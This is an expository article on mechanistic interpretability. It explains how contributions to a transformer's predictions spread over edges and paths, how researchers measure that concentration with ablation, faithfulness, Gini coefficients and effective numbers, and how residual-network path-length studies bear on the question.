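# How concentrated contributions are among the routes through a transformer

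## What the routes through a transformer are

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It has many layers of components between input and output, and almost any component can feed any later one, so the computation runs along an enormous number of routes at once. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, want to know how unevenly these routes contribute to a prediction. A handful might account for nearly all of it, or many thousands might each contribute a little.

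How concentrated the contributions are matters because researchers explain networks with diagrams. If a few dozen connections account for a prediction, a person can check what each one does. When contributions are spread across thousands of connections, a diagram of the strongest few dozen looks just as clear but misleads readers, because it leaves out most of what produced the output.

Published measurements disagree about how concentrated contributions are. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) identified 68 of roughly 32,000 connections in a small model as the part that handles one narrow task, completing a span of years with a later year. *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) tried to reproduce the whole probability distribution over next tokens, and across 13 models this generally took a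 large share of the connections. A few months later, the same group used a new search procedure in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) and recovered the most likely next token from about 0.1% of the connections, though the full distribution still took far more. The results differ partly because the teams tried to reproduce different things, and partly because they defined and removed connections differently.

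### The residual stream, nodes and edges

A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each later layer consists of an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention block contains several attention heads that run in parallel. At each token position, a head computes weights for that position and every earlier one, then brings a weighted mixture of the information there to the current position. An MLP block works on one position at a time, passing the vector through neurons that each apply a non-linear function to a weighted sum of their inputs.

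Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the channel between these blocks the residual stream. It is a running sum of vectors at each token position. Every block takes its input from the sum and adds its output back, and the stream does no processing of its own. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the sum at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

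Because the stream is a sum, the input to any block equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this as

y_i = f_i(y_0 + y_1 + … + y_(i−1)),

where y_0 is the token vector, f_i is the computation in block i and y_i is that block's output. A head in the tenth layer thus receives the output of a head in the second layer directly, with no relay through the seven layers in between.

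Researchers can draw a transformer as a graph. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, treat the attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes. An edge runs from one node to another if the first node's output enters the second node's input. In a modern transformer, each node has an edge to every node downstream of it. A path is a chain of edges from the input tokens to the output. Here, "route" means either an edge or a path when the difference does not matter.

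Researchers choose what counts as a node. As Conmy and colleagues describe, a node can be a whole head, part of a head, or a single neuron, and each token position can have its own copy of every node. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) instead treat the successive states of the residual stream at each position as nodes, and the heads and MLP blocks as edges that join one state to the next.

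### Counting the routes in GPT-2 small

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) analyzes a two-layer transformer in which each attention layer is a single node. The first attention layer receives one edge, from the token vector. The first MLP block receives two edges, the second attention layer three, the second MLP block four and the output five, for a total of 15. A path can enter or bypass each of the four blocks, so there are 2^4 = 16 paths. A twelve-layer model built the same way has 325 edges and 2^24, or about 16.8 million, paths. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the depth, while each added layer multiplies the number of paths by four.

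Research on these routes usually uses GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) describes paths through networks made of attention alone, where a path goes through one head or skips the layer at each step. In GPT-2 small, that gives 13 options for the attention part of each layer. The path can then go through the MLP block or around it, so each layer offers 13 × 2 = 26 choices, and the whole model has 26^12 paths, about 9.5 × 10^16.

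A head uses the residual stream in three ways, which that figure counts as one. The head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it can attend to, which sets the attention weights. It then copies a value from each position in proportion to its weight. An earlier node can influence the head through the query, key or value. If a path has to specify which, attention has 12 × 3 + 1 = 37 choices, a layer has 74, and the model has 74^12 paths, about 2.7 × 10^22. Listing them at a million paths a second would take more than 800 million years.

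The same graph has only 32,491 edges, as Hanna and colleagues report. Adding up the edges by where they end, with layers numbered ℓ = 1 to 12, gives the same total.

| Where the edges end | Inputs per layer | Earlier outputs entering each input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value inputs of the heads | 36 | 1 + 13(ℓ − 1) | 31,320 |
| MLP blocks | 1 | 13ℓ | 1,014 |
| Final output | one for the whole model | 157 | 157 |
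| All edges | | | 32,491 |

The 1 in the first row stands for the token vector, and the 13 for the twelve heads and one MLP block of each earlier layer. An MLP block also receives the twelve heads of its own layer, so its count is 13ℓ. The output receives everything, which gives 1 + 13 × 12 = 157. Almost all of the edges end at heads, because each layer's heads have 36 inputs in total and its MLP block has one. Counting one input per head instead of three lowers the total to 11,611.

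A subgraph with few edges can still have many paths. One per cent of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges is about 325, which is the number of edges in the twelve-layer example with one attention node per layer. That graph contains 16.8 million paths. A subgraph of GPT-2 small with one head and one MLP block per layer, and one input per head, would have the same shape. Keeping 1% of the edges can therefore produce a diagram that might fit on a large sheet of paper but has too many paths to read one at a time.

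Giving each token position its own nodes greatly increases the number of edges. Kervadec and colleagues, who draw the graph as Ferrando and Voita do, give the example of a 100-token input to a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, which produces 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges. The 100 positions form 5,050 pairs in which the source is no later than the target, so each of the first 31 layers has 32 × 5,050 attention edges. Each of these layers also has 300 other edges, because every position has one MLP edge and two edges that carry the residual stream forward. The last layer has only 3,203 edges, because only the final position affects the prediction. As a result, 0.1% of the edges is about 5,000 edges in this graph and about 32 in the graph of GPT-2 small.

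### Ablation, circuits and faithfulness

Researchers test whether a route matters by ablating (removing) it and observing how the output changes. They must replace the removed values with something. The masks of Kervadec and colleagues in effect use zero, and another option is the component's average value over a dataset. Hanna and colleagues relay a warning from earlier work that zeros can push a network outside the range of values it normally produces, so that it breaks even when the removed part was unimportant.

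The third option is the value the component takes on a different input. In one of the tasks that Hanna and colleagues use, the clean prompt is "The keys on the cabinet", after which the model should favour a plural verb such as "are". The corrupted prompt is "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". A researcher runs the model on both, then runs the clean prompt again with one edge set to its corrupted value. If the model's preference for "are" over "is" shrinks, that edge carried information about whether the subject was plural. This procedure, called activation patching, needs one run of the model for each edge, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that this scales badly. To avoid this, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, with some loss of accuracy.

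A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim accounts for a particular behaviour. To test its faithfulness, they give every edge outside the circuit its corrupted value and check whether the behaviour survives. Hanna and colleagues normalise the result by subtracting the model's score on corrupted prompts from the circuit's score, then dividing by the difference between the model's clean and corrupted scores. A value of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model on corrupted prompts.

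Faithfulness in this sense covers only the contrast between the two prompts. Both cabinet prompts are in English, mention a cabinet and call for a verb. The edges that establish these things have much the same values in either run, so patching them changes little and they are left out of the circuit, although the model still needs them. Ferrando and Voita saw this in GPT-2 small on a task where the model has to name the recipient of a gift. Several heads contributed to nearly every prediction but were not in the circuit that earlier researchers had found by patching. Ferrando and Voita's method also excluded these heads once they subtracted the contributions on contrasting prompts. Their results also depended on the choice of contrast. On the year-span task, a start year ending in 01 left the heads' contributions almost unchanged, while one ending in 00 made the heads that compare years less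 important. A prediction can therefore depend on much more of the model than a very small circuit for the task includes.

### Where contributions add up exactly

Talk of a route's share of a prediction assumes that contributions add up to the whole. For the simplest transformers they do. Elhage and colleagues start from a model with one attention layer and no MLP block. If W_E is the matrix that embeds the tokens, W_U the unembedding and H_h the operation of head h, the model is a product that multiplies out into a sum:

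W_U (1 + H_1 + … + H_12) W_E = W_U W_E + W_U H_1 W_E + … + W_U H_12 W_E.

In this example with twelve heads, there are 13 terms. The first is the direct path, which bypasses every head. It has access only to the current token, so it can only encode which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". Each of the other twelve is the path through one head. A second attention layer of the same size multiplies the number of terms by 13.

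In a full transformer, the sum that enters a node is still exact, apart from the normalisation described below. But passing the parts of an input a + b through the node separately gives the right output only if the node's function f satisfies f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), as linear functions do. Many neurons apply ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 3 and −2, such a neuron outputs 1. Taken separately, the inputs would give 3 and 0, and no rule determines how much of the 1 to attribute to each.

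Attention heads and normalisation raise the same difficulty. The attention weights depend on the residual stream through both queries and keys, and they multiply values that also come from the stream. Normalisation before each block rescales the stream's vector according to its size, so each contribution depends on the size of all the others. The usual remedy is to freeze these quantities. Elhage and colleagues describe running the model twice, recording the attention weights in the first run and using them as constants in the second. The logits of an attention-only model then become a linear function of the tokens, and its path terms add up exactly. Ferrando and Voita likewise treat the weights as constants for each prediction and replace normalisation with a linear version.

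Freezing the attention weights accounts for the information a head moves but not for why the head attended where it did. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) ran into this limit in *Circuit Tracing*, when an 18-layer model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Their graph showed paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but hardly any influence from "National". They suspect that "National" mainly affected the attention weights, which their method holds fixed. The larger path count for GPT-2 small, 2.7 × 10^22, is also not the number of terms in any such sum, because most of those paths enter at least one head through a query or key, where they change the weights and add nothing of their own to the output.

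### Sparse features and transcoders

MLP blocks remain non-linear even with attention and normalisation frozen, and a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, which makes neurons poor units for a diagram. Researchers therefore train a second network to find sparse features. These are directions in the model's vectors, only a few of which are active on any one token, and they often match something a person can name. For example, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, found a feature in GPT-2 small that responds mainly to fragments of Polish and other European surnames, such as "owsky" and "kowski". A sparse autoencoder, the older tool, learns to reproduce a vector from a few features. A transcoder instead learns to imitate an MLP block. It computes feature activations z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) from the block's input x,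 then computes the output W_dec z + b_dec. Training minimises the squared distance to the real block's output plus a penalty on the size of z, which keeps most features at zero. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features per layer for the Qwen-3 models.

If a transcoder replaces each MLP block and the other non-linear steps are frozen, one active feature has a linear effect on the input of another, with a strength that depends on the first feature's activation and on fixed weights. Ameisen and colleagues use this to draw an attribution graph, which shows the active features for a single prompt and their direct effects on one another. Their cross-layer transcoder lets each feature contribute to the MLP outputs of its own and all later layers. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model in place, the most likely next token matched the original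 model's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded very easy predictions. They therefore add error terms to each prompt's graph to restore the original output exactly, although matching outputs do not guarantee matching mechanisms. About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues report that a small part of the graph typically holds most of the significant paths from input to output. This finding is about the substitute network, and they test how far it applies to the original by changing features inside the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions.

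## Ways to measure concentration

Ameisen and colleagues report that a small part of a graph holds most of the significant paths. The meaning of this finding depends on how they score the paths and what they count as small. Several measures of concentration are in use, and they can give conflicting results for the same data. Suppose ten routes have attribution scores of 50, 20, 10, 6, 5, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, totaling 100.

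### Share curves, Gini coefficients and effective numbers

To draw a share curve, a researcher ranks the N routes from the highest score to the lowest and plots the fraction of the total that the top k of them hold:

share(k) = (s_1 + … + s_k) / (s_1 + … + s_N).

The top route in the example holds 50%, the top two hold 70% and the top three hold 80%. The curve also gives the smallest set of routes that reaches a chosen share. Three routes reach 80%, five reach 90% and seven reach 95%. Ameisen and colleagues use this kind of rule to prune their attribution graphs. The threshold is usually a matter of choice, because the scores may have no obvious cutoff. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that even the highest-scoring components in one model each held at most a fraction of a percent of the total, and the ranked scores had no gap or elbow.

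The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, reduces the whole curve to one number. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, sort the scores from smallest to largest, c_1 ≤ … ≤ c_N, with total C, and define

G = 1 − 2 Σ (c_k / C) × (N − k + ½) / N.

On a plot of the cumulative share in that order, G is twice the area between the curve and the straight diagonal that equal scores would produce. For the ten scores the sum is 0.186, so G is 1 − 0.372, or about 0.63. G would be 0 if all ten scores were equal and 0.9 if one route accounted for the whole total. This maximum approaches 1 as the list gets longer.

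*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains the effective number as the number of types in a perfectly balanced collection that is as diverse as the real one. It equals exp(H), where H = −Σ p_i ln p_i is the entropy and p_i is score i divided by the total. The ten scores have an entropy of 1.57 and an effective number of 4.8, so they are about as spread out as five equal scores.

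Ecologists use a family of these counts called Hill numbers, which *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) writes as D_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q)). A higher q gives more weight to the dominant members. D_0 counts everything above zero, which is 10 here. D_1, the entropy version, is 4.8, and D_2, which equals 1/Σ p_i², is 3.2. A researcher who reports an effective number therefore has to state which q was used.

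Gini coefficients and effective numbers behave differently when the list of routes grows. Duplicating every route would leave G at 0.63 but double the effective number to 9.6. Adding ten routes with a score of zero would instead leave the effective number at 4.8 but raise G to 0.81, and the three routes that hold 80% of the total would make up 15% of the list instead of 30%. Hurley and Rickard consider both responses of the Gini coefficient desirable, since they want a measure of how unevenly a population shares its total. For a transformer, a high Gini coefficient can therefore partly reflect how many near-zero routes the researcher included in the graph.

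Entropy depends on the scale of the scores if a softmax first turns them into proportions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) computes it this way to measure how a feature's scores spread over the vocabulary. With the ten scores as given, the softmax puts almost all the weight on the top route, and the effective number is 1.0. Dividing the same scores by 100 first gives 9.9.

### Heavy tails

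A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Two heavy-tailed distributions come up most often. In a power law, the probability density is proportional to x^(−α) above some minimum value, with α typically between 2 and 3 (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007, *Power-law distributions in empirical data*). In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of x is normally distributed.

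Power laws and lognormals can be more or less concentrated, depending on their parameters. For a power law with exponent α above 2, the top fraction P of values makes up a share P^((α−2)/(α−1)) of the total. The top 1% make up about 22% of the total when α = 2.5 and 66% when α = 2.1. In a lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, the top 1% make up about 37%. In an exponential distribution, which does not have a heavy tail, they make up less than 6%.

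Researchers often look for a power law by plotting data on two logarithmic axes, where a power law gives a straight line. This is weak evidence because other distributions can also look straight. A straight line through the logarithms of the ten scores and their ranks has an R² of 0.98, but a rule under which each score is a fixed fraction of the one before has an R² of 0.95. Larger samples can be ambiguous too. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three looked roughly straight. They call a straight line "a necessary but not sufficient condition". *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* gives a simulated example in which the line has an R² of 0.962 although the data do not follow a power law. It also describes data on links between blogs for which the line has an R² of 0.898, although a lognormal fits much better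 than the best power law.

Clauset and colleagues recommend fitting the power law by maximum likelihood, then generating many artificial data sets from the fitted law and checking whether the real data lie unusually far from it compared with the artificial sets. A researcher should also compare the fit with alternatives such as the lognormal, because the choice affects extrapolation. On log-log axes, a power law is a straight line while a lognormal keeps bending, so a line fitted to the top hundred edges may badly misjudge how much the thousands of edges below them contribute.

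### Positive and negative scores

So far every score has been positive, but real routes can also push a model away from the answer a researcher is tracking. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, mention attention heads that consistently lower performance, so disrupting them makes the model do better. The table below gives four of the ten scores a minus sign. The absolute values of all ten still add up to 100, but the positive scores total 71 and the negative scores total −29, so the net output is 42.

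| Rank | Absolute score | Share of absolute total held so far | Signed score | Signed running total as a share of net output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50% | +50 | 119% |
| 2 | 20 | 70% | −20 | 71% |
| 3 | 10 | 80% | +10 | 95% |
| 4 | 6 | 86% | −6 | 81% |
| 5 | 5 | 91% | +5 | 93% |
| 6 | 3 | 94% | +3 | 100% |
| 7 | 2 | 96% | −2 | 95% |
| 8 | 2 | 98% | +2 | 100% |
| 9 | 1 | 99% | +1 | 102% |
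| 10 | 1 | 100% | −1 | 100% |

The top route holds 50% of the absolute total, 70% of the positive total and 119% of the net output. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Shares of the net output can rise and fall as routes are added, and they become very large when positive and negative scores almost balance. Hurley and Rickard's measures use only magnitudes, so the Gini coefficient is the same for signed and unsigned scores.

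Keeping only the six positive routes gives 169% of the net output. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit can therefore appear to recover all of a model's performance with about half of the positive components and none of the negative ones. They call this an unsolved problem.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, uses two metrics to handle sign. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a fraction k of the edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f(k), and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area under |1 − f(k)|, and 0 is best. If the ten signed scores simply add up, adding routes from most positive to most negative gives a CPR of about 1.44 and a CMD of 0.54, while adding them by absolute size gives a CPR of 0.91 and a CMD of 0.14. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*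 (2025), CPR may be more useful for finding components that make a model perform well, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour. Computation density, Kervadec and colleagues' measure, is also an area under a curve, but it tracks the error in the full next-token distribution.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalizes methods for correctly identifying strong negative edges. CMD circuits rank edges by absolute score, so such a method includes these edges early, which lowers f and worsens its CMD score. The drop from 119% to 71% at the second rank of the table is an example.

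### Share, sufficiency and necessity

Calling a computation concentrated can mean that a few routes hold most of the total score, that a few routes are enough to reproduce the output, or that removing a few routes destroys that output. A share curve can support only the claim about scores. The faithfulness test checks whether a circuit is sufficient by ablating everything outside it. Checking whether the chosen routes are necessary requires ablating them and keeping the rest.

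Kervadec and colleagues found that the edges with the largest scores were often not enough to reconstruct a model's output, and they conclude that attribution scores cannot replace a test of sufficiency. A 90% threshold can also mean different things. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest set of top-ranked components that accounts for 90% of a model's preference for the correct answer. They measure that 90% by freezing the other components, so it has no fixed relation to 90% of the total score.

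Sufficiency and necessity do not imply each other either. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that reads from A and B. If C needs both inputs, breaking either one stops it but restoring only one does nothing, so each is necessary and neither is sufficient. If C needs only one of them, restoring either is enough and breaking either has no effect. The second case resembles the backup heads found in real models, which take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Removing one head at a time would therefore understate how much each head normally contributes.

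Breaking a behaviour can take far fewer edges than reproducing it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studies how four models decide whether a person or a thing should come next. For example, "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" calls for a thing or event. To reach 85% faithfulness, Qwen 3 4B needed 1.74% of its edges, and GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B needed between 7% and 13%. Ablating the 20 top-ranked edges brought faithfulness below 10% in all four. Other sets of 20 edges did no comparable damage, and a new search after removing the circuit found no strong backup.

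Necessity also needs a baseline, because removing any large part of a network does some harm. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare the damage from ablating a circuit with the damage from ablating a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. They define necessity as

(accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model.

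If a model scores 90%, 80% without the random set and 30% without the circuit, necessity is (80 − 30)/90, or 0.56. Across five models and six tasks, circuits made of heads and MLP blocks generally passed this test, except on Boolean logic. But with components ranked by a gradient-based method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of the other tasks. The circuits shared many MLP blocks. So a component can be necessary for a task because the model needs it for almost every task.

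*Query Circuits* (2025) tests whether a circuit is necessary by keeping only the edges outside it. Those edges were about as faithful as random circuits, which scored 0.1 to 0.2 instead of 0 on two multiple-choice benchmarks. A score slightly above zero after removing a circuit is therefore not clear evidence that the circuit missed something.

### Multiplication along a path

Concentration among paths differs from concentration among edges because weights multiply along a path. Suppose a computation has ten steps, and at each step 0.8 of the weight goes through one branch and 0.2 through the other. Each of the 2^10 = 1,024 paths has a weight equal to the product of its ten factors, and these weights add up to 1. This example only illustrates the arithmetic, and nobody has measured such a pattern in a transformer, where each step splits its weight unequally among many branches and some contributions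 are negative.

| Weak branches taken | Number of paths | Weight of each path | Paths so far | Weight held so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.107 | 1 | 11% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.0268 | 11 | 38% |
| 2 | 45 | 0.0067 | 56 | 68% |
| 3 | 120 | 0.0017 | 176 | 88% |

The strongest 56 paths (5.5%) hold 68% of the weight, and the strongest 176 hold 88%. The entropy of each step is 0.50, so the effective number of paths is exp(10 × 0.50), about 149. The logarithm of a path's weight is a sum of ten terms, one per step, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a normal distribution. The path weights are therefore roughly lognormal, so multiplication alone can produce a heavy tail without a power law.

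With 50 steps there are 2^50, or about 10^15, paths. Each step sends a fifth of its weight down the weak branch, so most of the weight lies on paths that take that branch about ten times. Information theorists call these paths the typical set. There are about 2^36, or 7 × 10^10, of them, which is less than 0.01% of all paths. The strongest path holds only 0.0014% of the weight.

The same computation has 100 edges, and the 50 strong ones each carry 80% of the weight at their step. Keeping only those 50 would leave a single path, which holds 0.0014% of the total weight. A diagram that includes most of the weight on edges can therefore leave out almost all of the weight on paths.

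Contributions can be concentrated in a small fraction of the routes without being concentrated in a small number of them. In GPT-2 small, 0.1% of the edges is about 32, but 0.1% of the paths is about 95 trillion.

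## Which path lengths carry the gradient in residual networks

The idea that a deep network works as a collection of short paths comes from image classification and predates the transformer. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced residual networks (ResNets) in 2015. Each block in a ResNet adds its output to its own input:

y_i = y_(i−1) + f_i(y_(i−1)).

In most of the networks below, f_i consists of two convolutional layers with normalisation and ReLU. A transformer's residual stream has the same form, and researchers have since measured path lengths in transformers too.

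Residual networks made it possible to train models with more than a thousand layers. Earlier designs failed at such depths partly because of vanishing gradients. Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient of the error, which travels backward from the output, and every layer on the way can shrink it. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, argued that most of the gradient in a residual network flows through short paths that skip most of the blocks, and that the gradient does not stay strong through the network's full depth.

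### Unrolling three blocks

Substituting the equation into itself for three blocks gives

y_1 = y_0 + f_1(y_0)

y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))

y_3 = y_2 + f_3(y_2).

Writing out y_2 in the last line gives four terms: the input y_0 and the output of each block. Block 3 receives the sum of y_0 and the outputs of blocks 1 and 2.

As in a transformer, a path through a residual network can enter or bypass each block, so a network with three blocks has 2^3 = 8 paths. One path bypasses every block, three enter one block, three enter two, and one enters all three. A network with n blocks has 2^n paths. The number that enter exactly k blocks, and so have length k, is C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k blocks out of n. Path lengths therefore follow a binomial distribution centred on n/2.

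Veit and colleagues worked mainly with a 110-layer ResNet that has 54 blocks and 2^54, or about 1.8 × 10^16, paths. The paths go through 27 blocks on average, and more than 95% of them go through 19 to 35.

### Deleting and shuffling blocks

Veit and colleagues trained this network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and then altered it without further training. They first deleted one block at a time, leaving its skip connection in place. Error rose modestly when they deleted one of the few blocks that reduce the resolution of the image representation, and no other deletion made a noticeable difference. In a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without skip connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. A 200-layer ResNet trained on the larger ImageNet gave results similar to those of the 54-block network.

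They attributed the difference to VGG having only one path, while deleting a block from the ResNet leaves half of its paths intact. They took the result as evidence that the paths do not depend strongly on one another. Training with stochastic depth, which drops random blocks from each batch, made the network only slightly more robust, so ordinary training already produces most of this resilience.

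When Veit and colleagues deleted several blocks at random, error rose smoothly with the number deleted. After 10 deletions, 2^44 paths remain, about a thousandth of the original number. (The paper gives the fraction as 10^−6, which is the figure for 20 deletions.) With 10 deletions, error was around 20%, compared with about 6% for the intact network. Performance dropped severely after 20 deletions.

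They also swapped random pairs of blocks, and error again rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, point out that this test is limited because only blocks with matching dimensions can be swapped. Each block therefore stayed within its stage, a run of blocks that work at the same resolution.

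### Sampling the gradient by path length

To measure how much gradient a path of length k carries, Veit and colleagues ran a batch of training images forward through the whole trained network. On the backward pass, they picked k blocks at random and sent the gradient only through the function f_i in those blocks and only through the skip connection in the other 54 − k. They recorded the norm (magnitude) of the gradient vector that reached the input, and repeated this 1,000 times for each k. The norm fell roughly exponentially with k.

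Multiplying the average gradient norm at each path length by the number of paths of that length estimates how much gradient that length contributes. Almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. Veit and colleagues call these the effective paths and their range of lengths the effective path length.

A simple model explains why the range lies well below 27. Suppose, as a simplification, that each block a path enters multiplies the gradient by the same factor a. Paths of length k then supply an amount proportional to C(54, k) × a^k. This is shaped like a binomial distribution in which a path enters each block with probability a/(1 + a) instead of ½, so the peak is near 54a/(1 + a). Fitting a to put the peak in the middle of the measured range gives a = 0.26, for which the peak is near 54 × 0.206, or about 11 blocks. *The Loss Surface of Residual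 Networks* (Littwin and Wolf, 2016) derives the same formula for the dominant length from a model borrowed from statistical physics.

| Blocks on the path | Number of paths | Share of all paths | Share of summed gradient if a = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3.4 × 10^5 | below 0.000001% | 0.8% |
| 5–11 | 1.3 × 10^11 | 0.0007% | 55% |
| 12–17 | 8.2 × 10^13 | 0.45% | 42% |
| 18–54 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 99.5% | 2% |

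In the model, paths of 5 to 17 blocks carry 97% of the gradient, in line with the experiment. These paths are 0.45% of the 2^54 total, but that is still about 8 × 10^13 paths, and the strongest single path, which skips every block, carries 0.0004% of the gradient. The example with branches of 0.8 and 0.2 showed the same pattern.

The calculation also adds gradient norms without regard to direction. Gradients from different paths can reinforce or cancel one another, so the sum is only an upper bound on the norm of the combined gradient. If the directions were unrelated, the squared norms would add instead, and the same decay would put the peak at about 3 blocks.

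Veit and colleagues tested their conclusion by training a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active for each batch of images. Paths through a 23-block network have an average length of 11.5 blocks, and about 99% are 5 to 17 blocks long. The new network had an error of 5.96%, against 6.10% for a network trained in full, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that training does not need paths longer than 23 blocks, but weaker evidence for the exact range of 5 to 17, because the test controlled how many paths had each length, not how much gradient they carried. If the gradient decayed with path length at the same rate in the 23-block networks as in the full network, most of it came from paths of around 5 blocks.

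### Exact for gradients but not for outputs

For a given input, the derivative of a residual network's output with respect to that input is a product of matrices, (I + J_n) … (I + J_1). I is the identity matrix, and J_i contains the derivatives of f_i at the input that block i actually receives. For three blocks, multiplying out gives

I + J_1 + J_2 + J_3 + J_2 J_1 + J_3 J_1 + J_3 J_2 + J_3 J_2 J_1,

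with one term for each of the eight paths. Veit and colleagues sampled terms of this kind, because they ran every batch forward through the whole network before they chose a path. The split of the gradient into 2^n paths is therefore exact.

The output does not split into a sum over paths as the gradient does. Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016), in *Wider or Deeper*, object that f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0)) does not equal f_2(y_0) + f_2(f_1(y_0)) when f_2 is non-linear. Suppose a two-block network works on single numbers, with y_0 = 1, f_1 multiplying by −2 and f_2 a ReLU. The first block gives y_1 = 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the output is −1 + 0 = −1. Running the four paths as separate networks gives 1, −2, ReLU(1) = 1 and ReLU(−2) = 0, which add up to 0. The derivative still splits correctly. ReLU has slope 0 at −1, so J_2 = 0, and the four terms 1, −2, 0 and 0 add up to the correct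 derivative of −1.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a two-block ResNet contains three sub-networks, one for each term that can stand alone: y_0, f_1(y_0) and f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0)). By this count, the number of sub-networks grows linearly with depth, not exponentially.

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, recover an exponential number of terms for the output by changing what each term contains. They multiply every block's output by a factor λ and expand the network in powers of λ:

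R(z) = z + λ Σ F_i(z) + λ² Σ F_j′(z) F_i(z) + …,

where the second sum runs over all pairs with block i before block j. A path through two blocks now contributes the derivative of the later block applied to the output of the earlier one, instead of F_j(F_i(z)). There are at least C(n, k) terms with k blocks, and about 2^n in total.

Dherin and Munn present this as a proof of the ensemble view, but it only partly answers Wu and colleagues. The terms are not shallow networks that can be run on their own, and those with three or more blocks involve higher derivatives that Dherin and Munn describe as much harder to interpret. Keeping just a few terms also gives a good approximation only when λ is small, and a standard ResNet has λ = 1.

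Even an exact split of the gradient does not measure how much each path contributed to a prediction, because a gradient describes how the output would respond to a small change in the input. A block that adds the same vector to every image has a derivative of zero, so no path through it carries any gradient, although that vector may affect which class the network chooses. In the example with two numbers, the derivative times the input equals the output, but only because neither block adds a constant. Batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts the activations in ResNets, normally adds constants.

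### Whether the paths form an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of separately trained models that average their predictions or vote. Losing one member does little harm, and accuracy changes smoothly with the number of members. Veit and colleagues observed the same smooth change when they deleted blocks from residual networks, although they concede that these networks are "not strict ensembles". An early version of their paper had a stronger title, which said that residual networks "are Exponential Ensembles", and the reviewers suggested the published one.

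The main difference from an ensemble is that the paths share weights. Each block lies on half of all paths and on about a fifth of those with 11 blocks, so two random 11-block paths share about two blocks on average. Littwin and Wolf write that the network is "not a real ensemble due to obvious dependencies", and Dherin and Munn call the analogy inexact because of the shared weights. Both papers still use "ensemble" for the mixture of short and long terms in their formulas.

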